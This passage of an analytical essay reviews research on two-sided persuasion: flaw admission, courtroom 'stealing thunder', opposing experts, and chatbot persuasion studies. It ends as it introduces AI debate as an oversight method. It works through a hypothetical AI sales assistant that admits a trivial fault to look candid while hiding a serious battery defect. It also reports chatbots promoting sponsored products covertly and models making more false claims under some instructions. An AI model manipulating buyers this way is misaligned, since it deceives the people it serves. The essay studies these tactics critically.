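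Admitting the flaw helped with less careful buyers in all three experiments and hurt with more careful ones by about the same amount. In an audience with equal numbers of both, the average effect would be almost zero. O'Keefe found an average effect of almost zero for drawbacks that advertisements admit but don't answer, which is compatible with large effects in both directions.

Ein-Gar and colleagues argue that a minor flaw helps because someone who isn't thinking hard forms an opinion from the first good point. The flaw then makes her look back at that opinion, and because it is too weak to overturn it, she sees the good points as better than before. In their test, 136 people read seven good points about a pair of boots. Either before or after the description, they saw a picture of the boots beside a slightly damaged shoe box. Distracted readers rated the boots 2.17 on a scale from −3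 to 3 when the picture came last and 1.45 when it came first. When it came last, they also rated the individual good points higher and thought the box less damaged. The order made no difference to attentive readers.

The attribution account doesn't obviously predict this. If an admission works by showing that the seller is honest, it should help most when it comes before the claims the buyer has to judge. Ein-Gar and colleagues also asked 75 distracted readers how honest and trustworthy the seller was, and found no significant difference between a description without the flaw, one with the flaw first and one with it last. But with only about 25 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, so their result is weak evidence that trust played no part.

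The experiments have other weaknesses. The boots description that included a flaw also had one fewer good point, which may partly explain why attentive readers liked it less. The break in the chocolate bar explained its low price, so it could have reassured buyers who wondered about the discount. The researchers reply that working this out takes thought, whereas the flaw helped only with distracted students. In the shoe box experiment, everyone saw the damaged box, so we can't tell whether seeing it last helped the boots or seeing it first hurt them.

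The statistical evidence is also weaker than three matching results suggest. All six comparisons in the table were very close to the usual threshold for significance, and by a standard two-sided test the one for students walking around just misses it. Even if the effect is real, experiments of this size should produce some much clearer results and some that are not significant. The published experiments may be the more successful ones from a larger set, in which case the true effects are smaller.

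The two accounts imply that different buyers are at risk. A clever seller would admit drawbacks to wary buyers who are reading closely if admissions work through trust, but would mention small flaws to people who are barely listening if those flaws work by strengthening a first impression. Both accounts may be right under different conditions, and an AI sales assistant could try to tell from the conversation which kind of buyer it has.

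### The laptop with tinny speakers

Suppose a manufacturer's AI assistant is selling a laptop to a student. The company knows the battery will lose half its capacity within eighteen months. The student mentions that she always wears headphones. The assistant praises the screen, the weight and the battery, then truthfully adds that the speakers are tinny.

Suppose the student thinks there are two kinds of sales assistant, candid ones and ones that will say anything to make a sale. Praise from a candid assistant would make her 95 per cent confident that a battery is good, while praise from the other kind would leave her at 50 per cent. If she considers the two kinds equally likely, her confidence after hearing the praise is .5 × .95 + .5 × .50, or 72.5 per cent.

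She also assumes that candid assistants mention a small fault in 80 per cent of conversations and the others in 20 per cent. After the remark about the speakers, the probability that this assistant is candid rises to .80/(.80 + .20), or 80 per cent. Her confidence in the battery rises by 13.5 points to .8 × .95 + .2 × .50, or 86 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the battery.

Her reasoning is sound if her assumptions are. But the company can instruct its assistant to admit a small fault in every conversation, at almost no cost. If companies that would say anything do this as often as candid ones, the remark about the speakers is no evidence of honesty, and her confidence in the battery should return to 72.5 per cent. Until she realises this, she will trust such assistants too much.

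An admission of a serious fault would be better evidence that an assistant is candid. Suppose half of assistants are candid and volunteer a battery problem 60 per cent of the time, while the others do so 3 per cent of the time. The probability that an assistant that volunteers the problem is candid is then .60/.63, or about 95 per cent. It has also probably lost the sale. An admission therefore deserves more trust the more it costs the seller in lost sales, and the admissions a seller most wants to make deserve little.

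A printed advertisement has to admit the same fault to every reader, including those who care about it, but an assistant can first find out what a buyer cares about and then admit a fault in something else. After the student mentioned headphones, the assistant could admit the speakers' weakness without risking the sale. For a buyer who watches films in bed, it could have admitted instead that the laptop has few ports.

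An assistant that sells many brands but earns a commission on only one laptop can also seem candid by talking frankly about the faults of all the others, which helps it sell that laptop. To interpret such criticism, the buyer has to know which product the assistant is promoting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which pooled 61 papers, found that disclosing sponsorship made people trust the source less and like the brand less. Since mentioning faults can increase trust, a seller who is free to choose what to disclose has a reason to mention them and leave out who is paying.

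Shoppers may not realise on their own that a chatbot is promoting certain products. In the book-buying experiment, Salvi and colleagues also instructed some chatbots to promote the sponsored books without letting the customer notice. Of the people who talked to these chatbots, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book. That was less than with open promotion, but more than the 26.8 per cent who chose one when the chatbot listed those books first and described them neutrally. Only 14.6 per cent of the people given the hidden promotion reported noticing any bias.

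Salvi and colleagues varied how the chatbot promoted the books, not whether it admitted their faults. A similar experiment could test the laptop case. Researchers would offer shoppers products with a known serious fault, and randomly assign the assistant to only praise the product, admit a trivial fault, or admit the serious one. They would then ask shoppers how much they trusted the assistant's other claims, and count how many bought the product. If more shoppers bought it after the trivial admission than after praise alone, the admission would have made them worse judges of the product, regardless of how fair they thought the seller was.

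### What a rival's assistant could expose

Suppose the student also talks to an assistant that sells a competing laptop. That assistant has good reason to look for the battery problem and tell her about it. It can also point out that the first assistant mentioned the speakers, which she didn't care about, and left out the battery problem that mattered to her.

The second point may do as much damage as the first. The student may forgive an ordinary sales pitch for omitting the battery, but feel deceived by an assistant that had seemed to be telling her the worst. The Army's "both sides" programme lost credibility in much the same way with soldiers who had expected Russian help. If the student does feel deceived, a trivial admission is risky for a seller who faces a well-informed rival, even though it works on a buyer who consults nobody else.

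However, the student has reason to discount the rival's criticism too, since the rival is also trying to make a sale. She would expect it to make a vague claim that the other laptop has a poor battery, whether or not that was true. The rival will do better with something she can check, such as an independent test or a guarantee that covers the battery for only a year. The first assistant can also try to inoculate her by mentioning early that every battery weakens with age and that people worry about this too much.

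The prospect of a rival can make a seller more candid. Suppose that learning about the battery would cut the chance that the student buys by 40 percentage points, whoever tells her. If there is a 75 per cent chance that a rival will tell her, the seller can expect to lose 30 points by staying silent, only 10 fewer than by admitting the fault. Any credit for honesty would narrow that gap, as would the risk of being caught hiding the fault. The seller might reasonably decide to admit the problem and offer a free replacement battery.

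This pressure applies only to faults that a rival can find and wants to mention. A defect that only the manufacturer knows about is as easy to hide as before, and so is one that both products share. If the two companies buy their batteries from the same supplier, neither assistant gains by mentioning them, and the student can question both at length about screens, speakers and ports without learning that both laptops will need new batteries before she graduates.

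## Two human advocates before one audience: debates, political framing and courtrooms

Since the 1950s, researchers have presented opposing cases to the same audience, using essays, political messages and mock trials. Such contests can have two outcomes that are easy to confuse. The two sides can cancel each other out, returning opinion to where it began, or opinion can be corrected, moving towards the better-supported answer.

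Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bus lane would save ten minutes. The councillor's talk raises this to 70 per cent, and the shopkeeper's brings it back to 50. The two talks have cancelled out, and the resident knows no more about bus times than before. If the lane would in fact save ten minutes, correction would mean that he ends up above 50 per cent after hearing both.

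When two opposing advocates cancel each other out, this protects a person who would otherwise have heard only the one who was wrong, but it takes away just as much from a person who would have heard only the one who was right. A warning that weakens true and false arguments alike has the same drawback.

### The same dispute as a debate and as an impartial account

In *Propaganda, Debate, and Impartial Presentation as Determiners of Attitude Change*, Jarrett and Sherriffs (1953) compared three ways of presenting a dispute about the relative value of men and women in American culture. On a Friday, 815 students at the University of California took an attitude test with a disguised purpose. The following Monday, they read a text and took the test again.

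One group read a strong argument for men, and another read a strong argument for women. A third read an impartial account in which a single writer set out both positions. A fourth read the positions as a debate, and a control group read an essay on another topic. The writer of the impartial account advocated neither position, so the account was not a two-sided message in the usual sense.

Jarrett and Sherriffs expected the one-sided texts to move readers towards the position argued, the impartial account to make them more moderate, and the debate to push them further in whichever direction they already leaned. The men's answers fitted all three predictions, though not every difference was statistically significant. The women's answers were hard to interpret because the women had leaned towards the pro-male position on the first test, which the researchers had not fully expected.

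So the debate polarised the men rather than leaving their views unchanged or correcting them. An experimenter who looks only at averages can easily miss this. If two readers start at 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale and the debate moves them to 3 and 7, their average is 5 both times, as if the two sides had cancelled out.

The result comes from one topic and about half of the sample. The readers all belonged to one of the two groups under discussion, so they had something to defend. Jarrett and Sherriffs also thought that the shift should depend on how emotionally involved people were, but they had no satisfactory measure of that. Still, the experiment is a rare direct comparison of one source presenting both positions with two sources arguing against each other, and it gives some reason to think that the format itself matters.

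### Does competition return people to their own values?

Political scientists came to the same question through research on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. In a 2004 chapter, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Support was 85 per cent when the question stressed free speech, but only 45 per cent when it stressed the risk of violence.

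A 40-point gap corresponds to an *r* of about .42, more than five times Allen's average effect for answering objections rather than ignoring them. Which side gets to speak can evidently matter far more than how that side handles opposing arguments.

Sniderman and Theriault objected that most framing experiments gave people one frame at a time, whereas politicians have opponents who reply. So in their experiments on the rally and on government spending for the poor, they gave some people both frames. People given both frames answered more in line with their own values than people given only one.

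The table shows how this could happen. The averages for the single frames are real, but the other figures are invented. Half of the public is assumed to put liberty first and half to put order first.

| Frame | In favour, liberty first | In favour, order first | Average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech only | 95 | 75 | 85 | 20 |
| Violence only | 65 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Both | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 |

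When people hear only one frame, some move away from the answer that fits their values. Hearing both frames lets each person choose the one that matters more to them. The average opinion then falls between the averages that each frame produces alone, which makes the frames appear to cancel out, even though people with opposing values have moved further apart.

This is close to what the men did in 1953. Jarrett and Sherriffs described readers as moving with their existing bias, while Sniderman and Theriault described people as finding the position that fits their principles. Sniderman and Theriault's kinder description seems fair when the question is whether to allow a rally, because that is largely about values. On a factual question, the same behaviour would be a failure. A resident's dislike of cars is no reason for him to conclude, after hearing both sides, that a bus lane will save ten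 minutes.

### When one side has the better argument

Sniderman and Theriault matched two good arguments and gave each the same exposure. In most campaigns, one side has a better argument or more money to repeat it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied both the strength of the arguments and how often participants saw them. They tested adults and college students on two issues, a hate group's rally and a proposal to limit urban growth.

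To find out which arguments were strong, they first asked a separate group of people to rate the effectiveness of various arguments. For the growth proposal, the strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and the weak one was that it would build stronger communities. The strong argument against was its economic cost, and the weak one was that voters were not competent to decide such a complicated matter.

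In the main experiments, a control group read only a description of the issue. Some participants read arguments for one side, once or twice. Others read arguments for both sides, in combinations that differed in strength and in how often each argument appeared.

| What people read | Average opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| One strong argument | Moved towards that side |
| One weak argument | Moved little or not at all |
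| Two strong arguments on opposite sides | About the same |
| A strong argument against a weak one | Moved towards the strong side |
| A strong argument against a weak one, repeated | Still moved towards the strong side |

Two equally strong arguments cancelled each other out. A weak argument could not offset a strong one, and repeating it did little to help. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

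In some conditions, presenting a weak argument beside a strong opposing one even left a side worse off than saying nothing. If readers had simply added up the effects of the arguments, a weak one could have helped its side a little or not at all, but it could not have hurt it. Readers must therefore have compared the two, and perhaps they took the weak argument as a sign of how little that side had to offer. Hass and Linder's students reacted similarly to a poor refutation from a single speaker.

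Chong and Druckman defined an argument's strength by how effective people found it, so their finding that strong arguments beat weak ones shows only that arguments people find convincing beat arguments they don't. It doesn't show that the strong arguments corrected people's mistakes. In a review published the same year, they warned that a strong frame need not be a better argument morally or intellectually, and may rest on exaggerations or lies that play on people's fears.

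Competition therefore makes people more accurate, on average, only if the side that is right has the more convincing case more often than the side that is wrong. Suppose a strong argument moves opinion 20 points when the opposing argument is weak, and equally strong arguments cancel out. If only the right side has a strong argument in 30 per cent of disputes, and only the wrong side has one in 10 per cent, the average gain in accuracy is 20 × (.30 − .10), or 4 points. If the two percentages are equal, the gain is zero. Chong and Druckman could not estimate these percentages, because neither of the issues they studied had a known right answer.

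### Competition spread over several weeks

In a 2007 study, strong opposing arguments cancelled out when people read them together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman spread opposing messages over separate sessions. One issue was the Patriot Act, the American law that widened surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. Messages supporting the law stressed the threat of terrorism, and messages opposing it stressed civil liberties.

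Most people gave more weight to the message they received last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Others held on to the opinion they had formed first. Chong and Druckman produced this difference by changing the task. They asked some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support, which encourages people to make up their minds as they read, and asked others to judge how dynamic the wording was. Those who made up their minds as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

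That fits poorly with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts that people who update after each message will favour the last speaker. But their model doesn't account for time, and these messages were in separate sessions.

In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran another experiment over time, this one on how to reply to an opponent's frame. They found that the best reply depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions when they hear the first frame tend to defend those opinions against the reply. If the first speaker was wrong, the people who paid the most attention to him may therefore be the hardest to correct.

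Arguments from two advocates that would cancel out when read together may therefore not cancel out when read a few weeks apart, regardless of which advocate has the better case.

### Revealing a weakness before the opponent does

Unlike a politician, a trial lawyer can count on facing an opponent. If there is a damaging fact about her client, she can mention it herself or stay silent and let the other side bring it up.

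Stanchi's *Playing with Fire* describes a disagreement among lawyers about whether to volunteer unfavourable information. Some believe that an adversarial system works best when each side makes the most favourable case it can, and that a lawyer who volunteers such information is doing her opponent's research. Stanchi cites a 1972 survey in which 93 per cent of lawyers in the District of Columbia said they would not disclose an unfavourable precedent that opposing counsel had failed to cite. Others reply that a judge can weigh an argument only against the opposing one, and that candour earns trust.

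Sponsorship theory is a psychological argument against disclosure. Under this theory, jurors expect each lawyer to present the best case possible, so if a lawyer brings up a fact that hurts her own client, they will infer that the fact is important and that she could not present it more favourably. For example, if a woman suing her employer for discrimination was fired from an earlier job, her lawyer should not bring it up, even though the defence probably will, and should tell the jury in closing argument that it is irrelevant.

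*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) used two simulated trials to test "stealing thunder", which means revealing negative information about oneself or one's client before someone else does. In the first study, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the last the defence lawyer revealed it first.

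The evidence did less damage when the defence lawyer revealed it first, and the second study, about a civil negligence claim, found the same effect. Sponsorship theory predicts the opposite. Williams told Purdue News in 2005 that the tactic also seems to conflict with the idea that first impressions matter most, because the jury first hears the worst evidence against the defendant from the defendant's own lawyer.

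The experiment's three versions allow two useful comparisons. The first, between disclosure by the defence and disclosure by the prosecutor, shows what a defence lawyer gains by going first when the fact is bound to come out. The second, between disclosure by the defence and silence on both sides, shows what she loses by disclosing a fact her opponent would never have found. O'Keefe's pooled comparisons were mostly of the second kind, which may explain why unanswered objections did harm there while stealing thunder helps in court.

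Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer didn't play down the evidence. They traced the effect to a change in what jurors took the evidence to mean. Presumably a juror reasons that the fact can't be so terrible if the client's own lawyer brought it up, which is almost the opposite of the inference in sponsorship theory.

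Stanchi, who reviewed the wider persuasion research for lawyers, was more cautious. She concluded that volunteering bad information and rebutting it early and in depth usually helps, but that a lawyer with a weak rebuttal or none may do better to say nothing. As with the councillor's objections, the choice depends largely on how likely the opponent is to raise the information.

Jurors learned the same fact whichever side revealed it, so the difference in their reaction came from the messenger. Stealing thunder therefore didn't correct them, and if the evidence was a good reason to convict, the tactic moved them away from the right verdict. However, the tactic lost its effect when Dolnik and colleagues had the opposing lawyer tell jurors that the other side had used it on them.

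### Opposing experts and the problem of general doubt

In 1993, the year of the first stealing-thunder experiments, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges should assess the reliability of scientific evidence before a jury hears it. If a judge let bad science through, the court expected rival advocates to expose it through cross-examination and opposing evidence.

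The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera spent much of the next 30 years testing that assumption, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one study, judges were as willing to admit an expert's research when it was seriously flawed as when it was sound. About 95 per cent of lawyers said they would ask the court to exclude the expert's testimony, whatever the quality of the study behind it. Jurors often failed to notice that an experiment lacked a control group.

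Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert would help jurors evaluate expert testimony. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied whether that expert's research was methodologically sound and whether an opposing expert replied. Some jurors read no reply, some read ordinary testimony from a prosecution expert, and others read testimony from an opposing expert who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

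An invented example shows what they were looking for. The table gives the percentage of guilty verdicts.

| Effect of the prosecution's expert | Sound defence research | Flawed defence research |
|---|---|---|
| No such expert | 40 | 40 |
| Makes jurors doubt all experts | 55 | 55 |
| Helps jurors see the flaws | 40 | 55 |

In the top row, jurors give flawed research as much credit as sound research. In the middle row, they discount both, so they are no longer too lenient when the research is flawed but are too harsh when it is sound. The bottom row shows correction, in which they discount only the flawed research.

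Levett and Kovera's results resembled the middle row. Jurors gave more guilty verdicts when they had read testimony from an opposing expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. The opposing expert cancelled out at least some of the defence expert's effect. Since all the jurors read a defence expert's testimony, the experiment can't show whether verdicts returned to where they would have been with no experts.

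*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) describes three more studies, whose trials included a sexual harassment case and a first-degree murder case. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. Some changes to how the expert testified seemed promising but needed further testing.

According to Kovera's review, jurors who heard an opposing expert questioned whether scientists in general accepted the research, and so doubted both witnesses. That is sensible for someone who can't judge the methods, since a matter on which two qualified people disagree is probably unsettled. But it means that an expert with a bad case can discredit an expert with a good one just by disagreeing.

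In another experiment, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial in which a forensic witness made invalid claims about matching hairs. A defence expert who explained the limits of this evidence led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge made no difference. This result seems to favour opposing experts, and the jurors did end up nearer the right view of the hair evidence. But the forensic testimony was always invalid, so the verdicts can't show whether the expert helped jurors recognise invalid evidence or made them doubt forensic evidence in general. Misinformation tests that use only false headlines have the same weakness.

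Cross-examination has a mixed record too. When the lawyer asking the questions understood the science, jurors became better at recognising a study with no control group. Similar questioning didn't help them with a study that didn't measure what it was supposed to, or with an unreliable psychological test. A missing control group may be easier to explain in a few questions.

The clearest example in this research of an opposing expert correcting jurors' judgment comes from a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other expert's study and why they undermined its conclusion. With that help, jurors did distinguish good research from bad. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the earlier experts failed because jurors could hear their criticism but not check it.

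The Station Road shopkeeper who tells residents that the August customer count is unreliable is asking them to choose between his word and the city's. He would do better to show them the August figures beside a count from October, though he would have no evidence for his claim if the two counts matched.

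## One chatbot answering the user's own reasons

A speaker has to guess her listeners' objections. If she guesses wrong, her rebuttals can backfire, as they did in Weston's civil defence experiment. A chatbot can ask the user what his objections are. If a Station Road resident says he opposes the bus lane because of the parking, the chatbot can answer that objection without mentioning drainage.

A chatbot that answers the user's own reasons is using refutation in conversation. If one AI can find out what a person doubts and address it, a second AI arguing the other side has to improve on that.

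### Asking believers for their evidence

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*, made this approach well known. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to argue against the theory. After three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

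Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. Among people in the first experiment, belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or after two months. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The average fall in belief was still about 20 per cent.

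These results could have several causes. The AI's evidence may have changed people's minds, or people may have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral. A patient, friendly conversation might also lower people's resistance, whatever its content.

### What happened when the researchers removed each part

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of the conversation with a GPT-4 model.

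| Version | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 137 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change people's minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Person rated the belief before elaborating on the evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
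| AI instructed not to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard dialogue, by an estimated 7.2 points (95 per cent credible interval 2.8 to 11.4, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 2001 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

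This comes close to a test of refutation. The user's reasons are the opposing arguments, and the AI either answers them or disagrees without answering them. But the instruction also removed the AI's own evidence and sources, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from answering the user's reasons.

The similar results for the other versions are less informative than they look, because the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The warning, for example, may have reduced the AI's effect by as much as 6.1 points or not at all, so this result doesn't firmly contradict the 6.8-point reduction that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with their intent disclosure.

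A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the AI needs a conversation to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent.

Most of the effect doesn't depend on a back-and-forth conversation. It may still depend on asking people for their reasons, because they had already written these down and the AI could answer them in its single message. Neither experiment tested a general case against the theory that ignored what the person had written.

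### Believers who had heard weak counterarguments

Before the conversations in the second experiment, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the arguments they had heard against their belief were "weak or unconvincing". The dialogue had a smaller effect on people who agreed more strongly (*b* = −3.51 points per standard deviation, 95 per cent confidence interval −6.39 to −0.64). The average effect was about 13 points, so the effect would be roughly 10 points for someone whose agreement was one standard deviation above the mean and 17 points for someone one standard deviation below it.

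Inoculation would explain this pattern, because people who have met only weak objections may have learned to dismiss objections in general. But the evidence for the pattern is thin. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, was 0.84, so someone who gave the pattern a 50 per cent chance before the experiment would now give it about 46 per cent.

The researchers also tested about a dozen characteristics after the fact, so a chance finding would not be surprising. Another finding, a larger effect for women, did not appear in their earlier experiments. How often people had heard counterarguments made no detectable difference, although an explanation based on inoculation would predict one. Committed believers also tend to call any counterargument weak, so the rating may only measure commitment.

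### Talking to 77,000 people about politics

Conspiracy theories often rest on factual claims that an AI can contradict, while policy opinions depend more on values. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on policy opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

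Some participants instead read a fixed 200-word message. In figures that Hackenburg and colleagues added in a revised version, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the message did. So the fixed message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, not far from the 79 per cent for conspiracy theories.

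Giving the model the person's reasons in advance hardly made it more persuasive. In one form of personalisation, the model received the person's initial rating and written explanation before the conversation. In others, the researchers used personal information to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

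The models that weren't given people's reasons in advance could still read any objection a person typed. The comparison therefore measures the value of having those reasons before the conversation starts. It doesn't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if it ignored objections altogether.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested different instructions on the models. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic one.

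The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. But the instructions changed more than the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that adding a fact to a conversation would make it more persuasive.

The conspiracy experiment suggests that making more claims may not make a chatbot more persuasive when it is answering the user's own reasons. The brief version made 8.5 fewer claims per conversation than the standard one, so at 0.30 points per claim it should have done about 2.6 points worse. It did slightly better, and the credible interval for the difference (from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better) excludes a loss that large. Perhaps a believer who gives two or three reasons needs only a few good answers, while someone with a general opinion about housing or tax doesn't give the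 AI specific reasons to answer.

The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. When given this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. When given other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore led it to make about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. Across all the models, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

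Inaccurate claims may not in themselves make a model more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones gave a model an advantage.

Listeners don't seem to penalise false claims either. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (*r* = .05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A second AI could be useful here, because even when a chatbot answers every objection, the user has no one else to check its answers.

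### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, language models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The results varied a good deal between studies, but there were too few studies to show why.

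The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, which gave the models little chance to benefit from their speed.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models in conversation and no longer found a tie. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose their issues, prepared for them and earned bonuses for changing minds. The AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on how the AI argued narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

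When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that roughly two fifths of the effect remained after one month. Opinions on policy seem to revert more than beliefs about conspiracies do, though no one has followed the conspiracy believers for ten months.

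Each conversation had only one persuader, so these experiments don't show what happens when both sides use an AI. The researchers suggest that power could then shift to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Comparing a chatbot's effect with the effect of refutation

The 12-point fall in conspiracy belief isn't directly comparable with O'Keefe's average *r* of .08 for refutational messages, which looks tiny beside it. The 12 points are the difference between a persuasive conversation and none, while O'Keefe compared two persuasive messages.

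The table puts both kinds of comparison on one scale. It assumes a standard deviation of 27 points, roughly the spread of opinions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British sample.

| Comparison | Type | Points out of 100 | Approximate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering objections or leaving them out (O'Keefe) | Two methods | 4.3 | .08 |
| GPT-4o conversation or fixed message | Two methods | 2.9 | .05 |
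| Conspiracy dialogue or single tailored message | Two methods | 2.8 | .05 |
| Instruction to use facts or basic instruction | Two methods | 2.3 | .04 |
| Fixed GPT-4o message or none | Persuasion or none | 6.1 | .11 |
| GPT-4o conversation or none | Persuasion or none | 9.0 | .17 |
| Conspiracy dialogue or unrelated chat (2024, second experiment) | Persuasion or none | 12.3 | .22 |

By this rough measure, answering objections matters at least as much as turning a fixed message into a conversation. The first row comes from much older experiments that used different topics and measures, so the order of the top four rows means little.

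Costello and colleagues reported a larger standardised effect for the last row, 0.79 standard deviations, or an *r* of about .37. They included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above, which left a spread of about 15 points. Dividing the same 12.3 points by a smaller spread gives a larger standardised effect without any greater change in belief.

### Has anyone varied how a chatbot treats the other side?

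In the closest experiment, *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?* (Schwede, Meyer and colleagues, 2023), 288 Germans saw a shopping chatbot recommend headphones. The chatbot either gave only good points or also mentioned a minor drawback, in a neutral, warm or competent style. Mentioning the drawback made no significant difference when the style was neutral. It made the recommendation more convincing when the style was competent and the chatbot more credible when the style was warm, each by more than a point out of seven. Higher ratings on either measure were associated with a greater intention to buy.

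But participants saw a screenshot and could not reply, and each combination had only about 48 people. The chatbot also never answered the drawback. The flu vaccine experiment did compare a one-sided correction with a refutational one, but its "chatbot" was only a label on a fixed text.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 Americans a page of search results on a disputed health topic, such as raw milk, with four results for, four against and four neutral. Some pages also had an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms, and it moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Having opposing arguments on the page therefore didn't cancel the effect of a one-sided summary. No page had a balanced summary, so one-sided and two-sided summaries can't be compared.

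*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared a balanced chatbot with one that always agreed with the user and one that always disagreed. The share of participants who changed their opinion was 31 per cent with the balanced chatbot, 33 per cent with the agreeing one and 59 per cent with the disagreeing one. The study had only 83 participants, and a balanced chatbot differs from an advocate that raises objections to its own case.

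No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to live chatbots that either ignore, acknowledge or answer their objections. Researchers could easily adapt Costello and colleagues' procedure to run this comparison, provided all three chatbots made about the same number of claims. In a fourth group, a second AI could defend the user's reasons.

The experiment would also need some users whose beliefs were true, since the AI in *Just the Facts* always argued against the theory. A rival that defended the user's reasons would be most useful when those reasons were good.

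## Human judges and two opposing AI advocates: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

A chatbot that argues for a false claim can answer every objection the user raises and leave out the others. In AI debate, a second AI raises the objections the user misses. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who could not find the flaw in an answer without help may still recognise it when the second AI points it out.

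### How the two formats work

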